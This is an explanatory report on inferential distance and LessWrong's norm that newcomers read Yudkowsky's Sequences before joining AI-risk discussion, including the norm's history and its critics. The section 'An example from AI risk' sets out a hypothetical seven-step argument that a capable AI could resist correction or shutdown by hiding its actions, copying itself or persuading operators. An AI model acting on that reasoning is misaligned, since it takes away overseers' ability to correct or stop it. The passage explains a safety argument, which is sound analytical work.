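# Inferential distance and the "read the Sequences first" norm in AI-risk discussion

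## What inferential distance means and what the Sequences are

Inferential distance is the number of concepts or steps a listener still needs before an argument can make sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, named the idea in a blog post, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (22 October 2007). He argued that people routinely underestimate the distance, so that explanations fail and each side comes away thinking badly of the other.

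The post is part of the Sequences, several hundred essays on rationality that Yudkowsky published mostly between 2006 and 2009, partly to prepare readers for his arguments about AI. Many people who discuss AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems do catastrophic harm, came to expect newcomers to read these essays, or learn their content elsewhere, before joining or criticising the discussion. Defenders of this norm hold that a shared background makes the discussion possible. Critics call it gatekeeping that keeps out people whose objections deserve an answer. A third group thinks the person explaining the arguments should give newcomers a shorter way to learn the background. All three groups rely on the idea of inferential distance, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

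LessWrong is the forum that hosts the Sequences. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early March 2009 and seeded it with his posts from Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson had written since November 2006. This report also refers often to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky co-founded it as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), and it took its present name in 2013.

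### The definition

LessWrong's glossary now defines inferential distance as the "amount of steps or concepts a person needs to share" before they can get their point across. An earlier version of the entry described it as a gap between two people's "background knowledge and epistemology", where epistemology means their standards for what counts as a good reason. A later version, also since replaced, defined it as the number of steps of inference one person would need to reach the other's conclusion.

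Under the oldest wording, a listener can know every relevant fact and still be far from the speaker, because they don't give a certain kind of argument the same weight. Counting steps tends to obscure this. The glossary gives the example of a physicist who had somehow never heard of evolution. The physicist would be easy to persuade, since physicists already work with evidence, natural explanations and Occam's razor, which prefers the simpler of two theories that fit the facts. Someone with no scientific background would first need to hear what evidence is and why some kinds are better than others, and a short conversation has no room for that.

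Inferential distance is therefore a relation between two people on one subject. The physicist and the biologist may be close on evolution but far apart on contract law. The distance also has no unit, because nobody has defined a single step and one person may need five steps where another needs one. "A dozen steps" is therefore a figure of speech. A large distance also isn't evidence that the conclusion is true, since false beliefs such as astrology can take a lot of explaining too.

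### The argument of the 2007 post

Yudkowsky begins with the hunter-gatherer bands in which humans evolved. These bands had at most 200 people, he writes, and no writing, and they passed on knowledge by speech and memory. Everyone in a band had the same background knowledge, and one member could know only particular facts that the others didn't, such as the location of a new oasis. The person who discovered it had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis is, why it is good to drink water or how to walk. A speaker might have to introduce one new concept, but never two at once, and nobody had encountered a discipline whose conclusions were a hundred steps away from common knowledge.

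From this he concludes that some harsh judgements would have been sound in the band. Someone who made a claim without obvious support was a liar or an idiot. Someone who couldn't see what was blatantly obvious was an idiot or deliberately obstinate. And someone who made an unsupported claim, then grew indignant when others didn't believe it, had to be crazy. He thinks people still judge each other this way, although the speaker may now have years of study behind the claim.

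He adds two errors people make about other minds. The illusion of transparency is a speaker's mistaken sense that their meaning is plain to the listener, and self-anchoring is the habit of treating other people's minds as slightly modified versions of one's own. LessWrong's index page *Illusion of Transparency* lists four posts he wrote about failed explanation between 20 and 24 October.

In the main example, a biologist can justify evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation. The physicist finds this compelling, having grown up on a history of science, from Newton to Einstein, in which simpler explanations have repeatedly succeeded. Someone without that background finds the same statement mildly interesting, but it doesn't seem very useful for understanding office politics or fixing a car. So the listener decides that the biologist is arrogant and infatuated with a pet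 idea, and the biologist decides that nonscientists are idiots and that there is no point in talking to them.

Yudkowsky blames explainers for taking one step back when they need to take two or more, and listeners for assuming that one step should be enough. But he leaves the remedy to the speaker. A clear argument has to lay out a path "starting from what the audience already knows or accepts". The speaker finds the reasons for a claim and checks whether the audience accepts them. If not, the speaker looks for the reasons behind those, and continues until reaching something the audience does accept. Speakers who stop too early don't get through to the audience. They also lose people by visibly treating an argument as decisive before the audience has reason to.

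The remedy comes with a warning that speakers should not hint that they are a dozen steps away from the audience or have special background knowledge. The audience has never heard the argument about underestimated distances and will find the speaker condescending. The LessWrong glossary likewise notes that most people take offence when told that the gap is too large for a proper explanation. Answering a critic with "read the Sequences" fits poorly with this advice, because it tells the critic outright that the gap is large and explains none of the steps across it.

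The post contains no data, and its account of prehistory is conjecture. One commenter offered a similar evolutionary story about why children believe what adults tell them. Another replied that such stories are too easy to make up, and gave an example that predicted gullible adults and sceptical children. The claim that speakers underestimate how much they must explain could be true even if life in hunter-gatherer bands is not the cause, and psychologists can test it with experiments on people today.

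Two other comments raised more serious objections. One reader found the evolutionary explanation likely but thought it perfectly rational to refuse a claim until someone has laid out every step. When a claim is many steps away from what listeners already know, they cannot tell whether it is truth or humbug, and if they take such speakers at their word, they will accept both. If that is right, the listener's impatience with unsupported claims is partly a sensible defence. Another reader thought that evolution was a poor example, because a young-earth creationist may understand exactly what the biologist means and still hold that "God did it" is the simpler explanation. More background would not change that person's mind. The concept of inferential distance gives no test for distinguishing someone who has not followed an argument from someone who has followed it and disagrees, and the two can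 look much alike to the speaker.

### An example from AI risk

Many people accept that AI systems are getting more capable. People worried about AI risk add that a capable system could resist correction by acting to stop its operators from altering it or switching it off. To someone who has known the argument for years, the second claim seems to follow almost immediately from the first. But the full argument has about seven steps, and a newcomer can plausibly stop at any of them.

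1. Capability in this argument means skill at choosing actions that bring about some outcome. Knowing many facts is not enough. A newcomer who pictures AI as a program that answers questions may stop here, since an answer does not do anything by itself.

2. A system with this skill has a goal in a thin sense: its actions tend to produce a certain outcome even when circumstances change. It need not feel or want anything. Newcomers who hear "goal" as a claim about consciousness will reject the step for that reason.

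3. Skill does not settle which goal the system has. A reader's summary of Yudkowsky's essays, *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), puts the thought in terms of a "vast space of minds-in-general", in which a mind with almost any consistent property is possible. This is probably the commonest place to stop. People expect great intelligence to bring good sense with it, as they would expect of a wise person.

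4. Designers cannot yet specify or train in exactly the goal they intend, so the system may end up with a somewhat different one. The natural objection is that computers do what people program them to do.

5. Some intermediate aims help with nearly any goal, among them staying in operation and having resources. Researchers have tried to make this precise: MIRI announced a paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, "Formalizing convergent instrumental goals", on strategies that tend to be useful "for most possible ends". A newcomer is likely to answer that animals evolved a survival instinct and machines did not. The step needs no instinct, only a system that can work out what its goal requires.

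6. Correction counts as a loss by the standard of the present goal. Suppose that a system would reach its goal with probability 0.9 if left alone and 0.2 after its operators change it. Preventing the change is then worth up to 0.7 to it, and an attempt pays whenever 0.7 times the chance of success exceeds what the attempt costs. Someone who imagines the system welcoming correction, as a sensible person welcomes advice, will not accept this.

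7. A capable enough system would have means of resisting, such as hiding what it is doing, copying itself elsewhere or talking an operator round. Here the newcomer says that one can always pull the plug.

The stopping points are guesses about what a person must give up to accept each step, and the conclusion is only that resistance is possible. Still, the list gives a concrete example of Yudkowsky's diagnosis. When asked why a machine would resist being switched off, a practised speaker goes back one step, to step 6, and says that the machine cannot achieve its goal once it is off. A listener who lacks steps 2 to 5 hears this as a claim that the machine is afraid to die.

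If a listener has a 90 percent chance of following each step, and the chances are independent, they will follow all seven a little less than half the time (0.9 to the seventh power is 0.48). A listener who follows every step, but judges each one 90 percent likely to be true given the ones before, should likewise put the chance that all seven are true at 48 percent. The length of the argument therefore favours neither party, since it can cause an uninformed person to get lost and a well-informed person to doubt the conclusion.

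### What the Sequences contain

Yudkowsky dealt with distances like this by writing down the missing steps in hundreds of blog posts. Many of them were grouped into themed series with a set reading order, hence the name "the Sequences". In March 2015 MIRI published an edited version as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. *Rationality*, LessWrong's page on the book, lists the 333 essays under 26 sequences lettered A to Z and six larger "books".

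| Book | Sequences | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| I. Map and Territory | A–D | Belief, evidence and explanation |
| II. How to Actually Change Your Mind | E–K | Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning |
| III. The Machine in the Ghost | L–N | Optimisation processes, cognition and concepts |
| IV. Mere Reality | O–T | Science and the physical world |
| V. Mere Goodness | U–W | Human values |
| VI. Becoming Stronger | X–Z | Self-improvement and group rationality |

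The descriptions of subjects follow *Announcement* (2015), Rob Bensinger's notice of the coming release. Bensinger reordered the essays for MIRI and wrote the introductions. He explained that he and his colleagues chose the odd title to "filter for readers" with an interest in weird intellectual topics, or at least a tolerance for them. Yudkowsky's text stayed mostly the same, but the selection of essays changed considerably. The material on quantum physics and on metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true) became much shorter.

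No book in the collection is devoted to artificial intelligence. Books III and V are the most helpful for the seven steps above. Book III discusses optimisation processes, which include anything that steers towards an outcome, and Book V bears on step 4, whose difficulty depends on how hard human values are to write down. The sequence on quantum physics supplies none of the seven directly. Much of the collection teaches standards of reasoning, including how much weight a simple explanation deserves, which the biologist's listener did not know. This is a stronger reason to read widely in the collection if AI-risk writers and their critics differ mostly in epistemology than if the critics are missing two or three particular ideas about AI.

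### How long they are

Estimates of the Sequences' length on the forum range from half a million to a million words. One member who finished them remarked in the thread *Reading the sequences before starting to post* that at least it was "not a terribly dense million words". The estimates vary because people count different things. *Introduction to the Sequence Reruns* (2011), which launched a project to revisit the essays, defined the Sequences as 702 posts by Yudkowsky, from "The Martial Art of Rationality" to "Practical Advice Backed By Deep Theories", excluding quotation threads. At one post a day, the project would take almost two years. A LessWrong member used a program to count the words in the same posts and got 917,854, about 1.16 times the length of the King James Bible. The list wasn't final, since the organisers of the reruns still planned to drop some administrative posts and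 add others.

The 2015 book is much shorter. MIRI, which produced it, put it at about 600,000 words, and Bensinger expected about 1,800 pages. He reported adding 58 posts that had never belonged to a named sequence and removing 105 that had, which implies that the old named sequences held roughly 380 posts, a little over half of the 702. At 250 words a minute, the book takes forty hours to read and the full run of posts takes about sixty-one, so a newcomer told to read the Sequences may want to ask which version is meant.

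## How the Sequences became expected reading for talk about AI risk

In October 2007, within days of naming inferential distance, Yudkowsky published *Double Illusion of Transparency*, which explains why he had begun teaching so far back from his real subject. In December 2002, he had been telling people in an internet chat room that words, like all other useful forms of thought, are secretly a form of Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference means holding beliefs as probabilities and using Bayes's theorem to revise them as evidence comes in. One listener didn't follow. This worried Yudkowsky because the man had been very enthusiastic until then and had been repeating Yudkowsky's own phrase to others, that Bayes was "the secret of the universe".

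Yudkowsky took him into a private chat and went back a step, to prerequisites he had thought obvious. The man didn't understand those either. So Yudkowsky went back to Bayes's theorem, and found that his follower could not use it to work out p(b|y), the probability that a yellow fruit is a banana. The man kept confusing this with p(y|b), the probability that a banana is yellow. The two can differ a good deal. Suppose a basket holds 100 fruits, 20 of them bananas, and that 18 of the bananas and 12 of the other fruits are yellow. Then p(y|b) is 18/20, or 0.9. The theorem multiplies this by the share of fruits that are bananas (0.2) and divides by the share that are yellow (0.3), so p(b|y) is 0.6.

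The "double" in the title refers to two mistakes. Yudkowsky had assumed that his listeners understood what he meant, and that when they repeated his sentences back in slightly different words, they meant what he would have meant. A teacher who makes the second mistake can't use feedback, because agreement sounds the same whether or not the student has understood.

He concluded from this that properly explaining something complicated takes months or years. Until that day he had thought universities existed mainly to control credentials, since anyone could learn from books. He also decided that nobody had taken up his ideas about artificial intelligence because they rested on conclusions about human rationality that he had reached before he thought about AI and had never taught. He wrote that nothing he said about AI would make sense unless he started at the beginning. Otherwise, listeners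 would just decide that "emergence", the idea that intelligence arises from many simple parts interacting, was a better explanation. He discarded almost everything he had written before 2003 and wrote an introduction to Bayes's theorem, meant to be clear enough for schoolchildren. He admits that it wasn't that clear, and that Bayes's theorem was not the beginning either.

The story is one man's recollection, five years later, of one conversation. It shows that a follower can repeat a slogan without being able to use the idea behind it, but not that people ignored the man's views on AI because they lacked the foundations. People also ignore ideas that are wrong or badly explained. One commenter on the post thought the most common reason something is hard to explain is that it is nonsense. Another thought that people who say "I can't explain it to you" usually don't understand the matter themselves.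 A person could also fail the banana problem and still follow all seven steps of the AI argument in the previous section, including step 6, which only requires comparing two probabilities.

The anecdote also points to a problem with the later reading norm. The man who failed had absorbed the vocabulary and was spreading it. If his fluency misled Yudkowsky in 2002, the same kind of fluency can mislead anyone who takes familiarity with the Sequences as a sign of understanding.

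### The essays as groundwork, 2007 and 2008

Yudkowsky kept AI mostly in the background during the first year of the Sequences. By the time he posted "My Strange Beliefs" on 30 December 2007, readers had noticed how often his examples came from transhumanism, the movement that hopes to improve humans through technology. According to an entry in LessWrong's *2007 Articles/Summaries*, apparently about this post, he answered that making converts was not his reason for bringing up transhumanism.

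Yudkowsky was more direct in print about what he wanted people to read first. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter of an Oxford volume on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that people overestimate how well they understand AI, and that cognitive biases do more harm where evidence is thin. He strongly recommended that readers read his companion chapter on those biases before continuing. This was an early and very modest form of the reading norm, since he recommended only one chapter from the same book and explained why.

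On the blog, Yudkowsky expected readers to cover far more background. He began a long series on quantum mechanics on 9 April 2008 and interrupted it on 31 May with *A Premature Word on AI*, a reply to Robin Hanson, the AI researcher Roger Schank and others. He argued that building a friendly general AI (one that is safe and good for people) is not an insurmountable problem. The title suggests that he would rather have finished the groundwork first.

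Four days later, in *Why Quantum?*, he gave about a dozen reasons for covering the physics, several of which concerned AI. He favoured the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. He thought the arguments for it were overwhelming and that physicists who rejected it were making specific errors in probability theory. He called the problems in AI "around a hundred times less clear-cut". If many scientists could not settle the easier problem without an authority to tell them the answer, he argued, people working on AI would have to reason much better than the average scientist. He added that anyone who wants to tackle challenges on that scale "can't just learn a bunch of AI stuff".

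Yudkowsky's series on quantum physics served as practice in following an argument to a strange conclusion when experts disagreed, a skill readers would need again when he came to AI. That is why the series could count as preparation for the argument about AI, even though it supplies none of that argument's steps.

He also wanted the series to earn him some credibility. Readers who had seen how much support he had for one strong opinion might suspect that he had similar support for others, even when he did not have two months to set it out. He said that he disliked asking for trust but might ask for it "if your life is at stake". One reader asked about adverse selection. An author may decline to defend at length the opinions that have the weakest support, in which case a good argument about physics is little evidence for them.

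Others attacked the physics. The commenter Mitchell Porter complained that many-worlds had no version compatible with relativity and no derivation of the probabilities that quantum theory predicts, and that Yudkowsky had ignored rival interpretations. Years later, a reader with some graduate coursework in physics called most of the series wrong. Another replied that many people with graduate training in physics had checked it over the years and, as far as he could tell, found no significant factual errors. A few mistakes matter little to someone who reads the series to learn habits of reasoning, but they are more serious if its purpose is to show that Yudkowsky deserves belief on other subjects.

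Near the end of the post, Yudkowsky describes getting tired of "trying to communicate across vast inferential distances". He was relieved that he could now link to the concept of inferential distance instead of explaining it from scratch. Eight months earlier he had proposed a different remedy, telling speakers to start from what their own audience accepts. A link sends readers to an explanation written for a general audience and leaves them to work through it. This saves the writer effort but burdens a reader who disagrees about one point and receives a month of essays in reply.

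The wording on LessWrong could be firm. *Quantum Physics*, the index page for the series on that subject, advises that the series is "Not dispensable reading", although the exact reasons are hard to explain in advance. But *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, a guide to the same essays, also offers several shorter routes, including one with just the science for students confused by their textbooks, and nobody checked which route readers took, if any.

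### From linked posts to a canon, 2009 to 2015

The essays depended on one another before anyone told newcomers to read them all. Many open with a line naming the posts they follow up. If each essay builds on two earlier ones, a thorough reader who traces them back three levels could have as many as fourteen others to read. In the comments on *Why Quantum?*, readers said this made the series hard to recommend. They had to tell a friend to start at a certain post, use the links at the top to go forward, and skip the posts by other authors. One reader asked for a single page that outlined the argument and listed the posts in the best order, and several others agreed. Much of the early demand for a reading list came from admirers who wanted something to give their friends.

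When LessWrong opened in March 2009, its first members were mostly people who had liked the essays and wanted to talk in the same way, so they already shared a background. The site's *New User's Guide to LessWrong* adds that Yudkowsky had an ulterior motive in founding it, which was that rationality would help people think about AI. So the forum could look like a general club for clear thinking while its founder saw it as preparation for a particular argument. On his own website, Yudkowsky directs people who want to read his work to the indices of these essays, and asks them to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

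By the time forum members were disputing SIAI's claims in 2010, some of them were saying that the Sequences made discussion there possible. *Yes, a blog*, a post from about that year, recommends LessWrong to sceptical friends. Its author recalls that a productive abstract conversation used to require a few days of establishing context with the other person, and says that the Sequences now provide that context. The post also recommends LessWrong to people who disagree with it, because reading it would help them explain their disagreement. Its author had also compiled an abridged list of the essays for readers with a strong background in mathematics and science, who could skip a good deal.

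This was advice, and the replies show that members disagreed about it. One commenter found it "overwhelming" for a newcomer to receive the full list and asked which single essay to send instead. The same person noted that the essays that now mattered most to them had been incomprehensible a year earlier. Another nominated "Truly Part of You" as the best one-article summary of the site but found it missing from the official list of Sequences. Some members thought it unrealistic to expect every newcomer to study a million words of philosophy first, and others encouraged people to read in whatever order they liked. By custom, a newcomer who ignored the essays could expect someone to mention them, but the advice varied from person to person.

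SIAI meanwhile wanted a version of the Sequences for people who would never read a blog archive. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, interviewed Jasen Murray and others at SIAI. They told him that Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality by taking the Sequences and "turning them into readable, marketable books", which suggests they thought the essays were not readable or marketable enough as they stood. Two of Yudkowsky's colleagues, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, were trying to place the group's ideas in academic publications, so SIAI had another way to reach outsiders that did not depend on the Sequences. It was also planning a ten-week "Rationality Bootcamp" for that summer.

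Forum members tried to make the archive easier to get into by rereading it together. In the reruns that began in 2011, a volunteer put up one old post at a time with a short summary from the site's wiki, and readers discussed it in a new thread rather than under the original. The notice for the rerun of *Why Quantum?* gives the original's date, 4 June 2008, a one-sentence summary and the name of the previous post in the series. Anyone could help by writing summaries or putting up the next day's post. The reruns let newcomers read along with others on a schedule, though one essay a day was a slow way to get through the archive. Taking part was optional, and the barriers that one member proposed in 2012 to make the forum more exclusive did not yet exist.

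The book that MIRI published in 2015 differed from the one Yudkowsky had first imagined. In 2008 he called his posts raw material for a popular book on rationality, and expected "maybe a tenth of this material, or less" to go into it. He thought the quantum physics series would probably be left out. The 2015 edition kept far more than a tenth, including some of the physics. It solved the problem of what order to read the posts in, since a newcomer could now start at the beginning and read through, and "read the Sequences" could now refer to one specific work. But that work was still a very long collection of blog posts, not the short popular book that he had planned and SIAI had described to GiveWell.

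### The moderation change of 2023

For LessWrong's first fourteen years, its members enforced this expectation through votes and comments. In early April 2023, a member of the team that runs the site announced in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that moderators would take a larger part in enforcing it. Many new people were arriving who wanted to discuss AI but had no particular commitment to the forum's standards of discussion. According to the announcement, this shift had been under way for some years and had become much more extreme in the past few months. Some of the newcomers had come through an article Yudkowsky had just written for *TIME*, and a moderator reported that a number of them were calling the forum's members doomsday cultists.

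Two changes were to take effect within a day or so. New users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and voting would require a small amount of karma, the site's points for well-received contributions. The announcement also stated the reading norm, that people who take part in LessWrong are "expected to have absorbed the set of principles in The Sequences".

"Absorbed" is a weaker requirement than "read", and the announcement goes on to relax it further. People can sometimes discuss a particular point without knowing the principles and pick up the norms along the way. They need not read the essays in order, and can start with the *Sequences Highlights*, a 2022 selection of fifty. If other members are voting their comments down and they haven't read the Sequences, they are probably missing something that the forum regards as basic. In the discussion below the announcement,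 a moderator allowed that a newcomer could also absorb the concepts by "lurking a lot", or reading the forum for a long time without posting.

In a 2014 comment, which the site's guide for new users cites, Yudkowsky described the Sequences as 60 percent standard positions, 25 percent ideas that a reader could find elsewhere with effort, and 15 percent original. By that estimate, a well-read newcomer could have already met 85 percent of the content elsewhere. The figures are only his impression, and he also counted the choice and arrangement of the ideas as original work. Still, they make it hard to conclude that someone doesn't know the ideas just because they haven't read the Sequences.

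The announcement compares LessWrong to a university, which has a place for undergraduates but doesn't admit everyone. In April 2023, however, the moderators could not yet publish entry requirements as a university does. They expected newcomers to know the "LessWrong basics" and often found that a comment lacked some of them, but the basics were not well indexed or easy to point to. The moderators were still asking themselves which concepts people needed for most discussions, and how much of the existing debate about AI they had to know before commenting on it.

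The expectations for AI were more specific. A moderator said that posts on the subject would face a higher standard because there were so many of them, and named some reading, including an introductory FAQ on superintelligence by the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander, a long list by Yudkowsky of reasons to expect disaster, and a response to that list by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Newcomers were also expected to know two ideas by name: the orthogonality thesis (skill does not determine the goal), which is step 3 of the example in the previous section, and instrumental convergence (some aims help with nearly any goal), which is step 5.

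The moderator then said that a person whose first post on AI had fallen short should read for about sixteen hours, think seriously about one open question for about four, and write up the result. Sixteen hours is well under half the time it takes to read the 2015 book, and most of the named texts, unlike the book, concern AI directly. By 2023, then, there were two kinds of expected background, one about how to reason and one about what people had already argued on AI. Critics who are told to "read the Sequences" may not know which of the two they lack.

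The moderators expected critics to object. One of them admitted that the demand to absorb the Sequences looks at first like a Gish gallop, especially to someone who has come to dispute a single point. A Gish gallop is a debating tactic of presenting more arguments than anyone could answer. "Alas, that's just how it is," the moderator wrote, but he added that he would be fairly excited to see someone disprove individual claims from Yudkowsky's list. The announcement also acknowledges that there is "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and that doing so carries an obvious risk of groupthink.

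The team also drafted a message for people whose submissions it had rejected. The first reason it listed was failing to acknowledge or build on well-known responses and objections. One member worried that newcomers would think they could not question basic assumptions. He wanted the moderators to distinguish challenging an assumption from repeating an old argument, such as the suggestion that people could just unplug a dangerous computer. Someone else replied that a person with a new and good argument need not acknowledge earlier discussion at all, and preferred to tell people that the forum had already addressed their argument extensively. A critic can contest that version much more easily, because it is about an argument, which anyone can look up, rather than about what the critic has read.

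### What the guide for new users asks

The promised guide was in circulation by mid-May 2023. The site's lead administrator, who wrote it, compares LessWrong to a mathematics conference, where people will assume that you know calculus, but he adds that newcomers don't have to know every idea ever discussed there. As worded in May 2024, the guide treats the various expectations quite differently.

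| What a newcomer might do | Standing in the guide | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Read the guide itself | Encouraged | Nothing follows |
| Read the Sequences | Strongly encouraged | Nothing follows directly |
| Show an understanding of the principles in the Sequences, or at least not go against them | Moderators weigh it in a first post or comment | They may reject the submission |
| Respond to existing arguments on the topic | Moderators weigh it where it applies | They may reject the submission and point to earlier discussion |
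| Meet a particularly high standard when writing on AI | Moderators weigh it for new users | They may reject a contribution of no particular value whose author has not clearly tried to understand the site |

None of these documents has ever made reading the Sequences a formal condition of membership. The closest to a written requirement is the 2023 sentence about absorbing their principles, which specifies no test. The enforceable rule is that moderators review every first post and comment before it appears. They also watch the next few, and can later issue warnings, limit how often someone posts, or ban them. Everything else is custom, including the habit of answering a critic with a link.

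In practice, the rule and the custom support each other. Moderators judging whether a first post shows an understanding of the fundamentals will look for familiar ideas, and people who have read the Sequences will naturally use terms the moderators recognise. Someone who learned the same principles from a statistics course might pass easily, or might seem to be missing something. Moderators also have to tell from a few paragraphs whether someone who uses the right words can use the ideas, which is the same problem Yudkowsky had in 2002.

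The guide sets a much lower bar for open threads, where a newcomer can ask whether anyone has already discussed an idea. Newcomers can also question positions that most members hold if they show why the existing arguments are wrong. A contribution's strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. The guide's wording allows rejection of a contribution on AI when it both lacks particular value and comes from someone who shows no sign of having tried to understand the site. A valuable objection from someone who has read none of the Sequences should therefore be accepted.

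Outsiders can partly check whether it does get through. The site posts rejected submissions anonymously on a public page called *Rejected Content*, so that people can review the moderators' decisions. The guide gives no count of them and no breakdown by subject or reason. Someone would have to classify the posts on that page to find out how often moderators turn away critics of AI-risk arguments, and whether they do so for ignorance of the background or for bad writing.

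## The view that shared reading makes the discussion possible

In 2023, LessWrong's moderators compared the forum to a university, restating an old defence of the reading norm. One member described "read the Sequences" as a polite way of telling newcomers that the discussions rest on a common body of ideas, and that posting without some familiarity with it helps no one. On this view the essays are a prerequisite, as calculus is for physics, and few people think physicists closed-minded for expecting someone at a research seminar to know what a derivative is.

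Discussion of AI risk arguably needs prerequisites at least as much as a physics seminar does. An outsider can see from the equations that the seminar will be difficult, but the argument about AI uses ordinary words such as "goal" and "intelligence", which newcomers think they already understand. Someone who takes "goal" to mean a conscious wish has stopped at the second of the seven steps described earlier without noticing the step.

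In *Goals for which Less Wrong does (and doesn’t) help* (2010), Anna Salamon of SIAI explained when this kind of preparation is worth the time. For some tasks, feedback is plentiful and easy to get, so people hardly need to reason about them. She advised anyone who wants to sculpt to find some clay and a hands-on course, and she thought the same of cooking, selling and programming. But nobody can try both buying and not buying cryonics (freezing one's body after death in the hope of revival) and see which works better, so people have to rely on reasoning. The same is true of the long-term future of humanity. She reported that reading the Sequences had helped many of her circle "quite a bit" with this kind of reasoning.

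This explains why AI-risk writers care so much about how people reason. It also creates a difficulty for them, because readers whose judgement hasn't improved are unlikely to find out when feedback is scarce. One commenter on Salamon's post said that, in their experience, a fairly small amount of reading and practice had significantly improved many people's reasoning. A commenter called XiXiDu replied by asking how an outsider could tell that LessWrong was the right place to learn. He argued that outsiders can't judge its more unusual claims without a lot of study, and have no reason to study until they can judge them. Calculus is easier to trust, since people who never studied it can see what engineers do with it.

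### The cost of answering the same objection

In 2012 a LessWrong member complained in a post that "our phyg" was not exclusive enough. "Phyg" is "cult" with each letter moved thirteen places in the alphabet. The poster scrambled the word because other members didn't want search engines to connect "cult" with LessWrong. The joke later got its own LessWrong Wiki entry, *Phyg*.

The poster valued LessWrong for its high signal-to-noise ratio, and thought the ratio was high because so many members had read the Sequences. Most of the remaining noise came from people who had skipped some of the essays and made mistakes those essays address. Other members then spent time correcting beginners that they could have spent discussing open problems.

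The most persuasive part of the complaint concerns good critics. The poster knew that some people had read everything and still had intelligent objections, but found it hard to distinguish them from people asking yet again, "but won't the AI know what's right better than humans?" The poster therefore ignored all of them, and admitted to missing a lot of good material as a result. If the reading norm reduced the repetition, well-prepared critics might get a better hearing.

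Experienced people get tired of repeating themselves. Under an EA Forum post urging effective altruists to read the Sequences, one commenter described discussing alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, with people who had arrived in the past five years. The commenter said that most of these conversations consisted of summarising the essays, and that this got "pretty annoying after a while".

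How much the norm helps depends on whom it deters. Suppose that 5 of every 100 critical comments contain something new, and that a member has time to read 20 of them carefully. On average, one of the 20 will be new. If the norm deters 80 of the 95 people who would have repeated an old point, and nobody else, then 20 comments remain and the member can read all 5 new ones. But if it deters four-fifths of the people with new points as well as four-fifths of those repeating old ones, only one of the 20 remaining comments is new. The member is then no better off, and four new objections never appear. Nobody in the 2012 discussion had figures on whom the norm deterred, but a busy expert from another field could well be among the first to give up when faced with a million words.

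The replies to the 2012 post were mixed. One supporter wrote that people should read and understand all of the Sequences or go somewhere else, then withdrew this as too strong and asked only that commenters make an effort to read them. A lawyer interested in cognitive bias but not in AI said that a higher standard would exclude people like him. The original poster answered that this was fine, so long as people who hadn't read the material on AI and philosophy didn't write dumb posts about it. Another member had earned more than 1,000 karma while still partway through the essays, and recalled that fear of downvotes had been the biggest barrier to posting. Someone else pointed out that the forum was trying both to attract new people and to hold advanced discussions, which is difficult to do in one place.

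One commenter had seen "read the sequences" used as a counterargument only once in the previous week or two, so the practice may already have been in decline. The same person was more worried that LessWrong responded politely to intelligent criticism but rarely absorbed it, and could not recall the forum ever repudiating a major point of the Sequences. Another suggested that members link to the particular post that covers the objection and name its sequence, which would take only a little longer to write. The argument from repetition only justifies asking critics to read the answer to the objection they repeated, which may be a single essay.

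### Naming the step that fails

Shared concepts can also help critics say exactly what they disagree with. Salamon wrote her post after talking to a man she calls Jim, who wanted to improve humanity's future by raising awareness of the virtues of the free market. She noted that his plan would work only if his campaign increased enthusiasm for free markets in the United States, this led poor countries to adopt them more widely, welfare and education there improved as a result, and a world with more people able to think about the future turned out better. A commenter counted eight conditions in the plan and supposed that Jim was 80 percent confident of each. The plan would then have about a 17 percent chance of success (0.8 to the eighth power), although Jim might feel 80 percent sure of it.

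People who know that the probability of a conjunction (several claims all being true) falls in this way can make the point to each other in a sentence, then ask which condition is the weakest. A second commenter warned that people who learn about this error sometimes overcorrect by marking down any argument with several parts, even when the alternative is less likely.

The same applies to AI risk. A critic who writes that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to harm people could mean several things. If she instead writes that she rejects the orthogonality thesis because she thinks anyone who understands morality will be moved by it, readers can see that she stops at step 3 and why. Defenders can fairly say that this makes her objection harder to dismiss.

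However, it only works if both sides know the terms, and some of the terms are specific to LessWrong. A philosophy student on the EA Forum complained that Yudkowsky tends to reinvent existing ideas, and gave the example of "Requiredism", his name for what philosophers call compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if the laws of physics determine everything that happens. A philosopher who had taught compatibilism for years might not recognise it under that name, and LessWrong members might conclude that the philosopher hadn't done the reading.

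Shared vocabulary also has limits. *Limits to legibility*, another EA Forum post, argues that people can't currently put some of the main disagreements about AI alignment into explicit reasoning. It argues that these disagreements rest partly on black-box intuitions, which may have a good track record but can't show the steps behind a conclusion. The post's example involves Paul Christiano, who obviously knows the background; his response to Yudkowsky was on the moderators' reading list in 2023. If the post is right, people can share all the concepts and still be unable to identify the step where they disagree.

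### Standards that keep a forum readable

In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, Yudkowsky made a broader case for selectivity. He wrote that good online communities die mainly by refusing to defend themselves. People arrive because the conversation is good, then a fool joins in and it gets a little worse. The damage is greater when the fool is just articulate enough that others feel obliged to correct the mistakes, because the fool then dominates the conversation. Since anyone can leave an internet forum, it has to stay enjoyable for the people who make it worth reading.

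Much of this is an argument for strict moderation of any kind. A moderator at a forum for players of the video game World of Warcraft said on LessWrong that theirs was exactly this sort of garden, and its members mostly discussed how to equip their characters for the hardest battles. To justify a reading norm, defenders must also claim that people who share standards of argument write better comments. One standard in the Sequences is that beliefs should lead you to expect particular observations. If both sides accept it, they can ask each other for predictions and avoid some quarrels over words.

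The EA Forum post gives an example that may appeal more to critics. Its author once led discussions on an introductory course in effective altruism. When participants raised criticisms the author had never considered, a convincing reply would come to mind at once, and the author would feel very rational. The author credits the essays with making it easier to recognise this as rationalisation, the habit of finding reasons for a conclusion one already holds. A norm with that effect would improve the replies critics receive as well as the criticisms they make.

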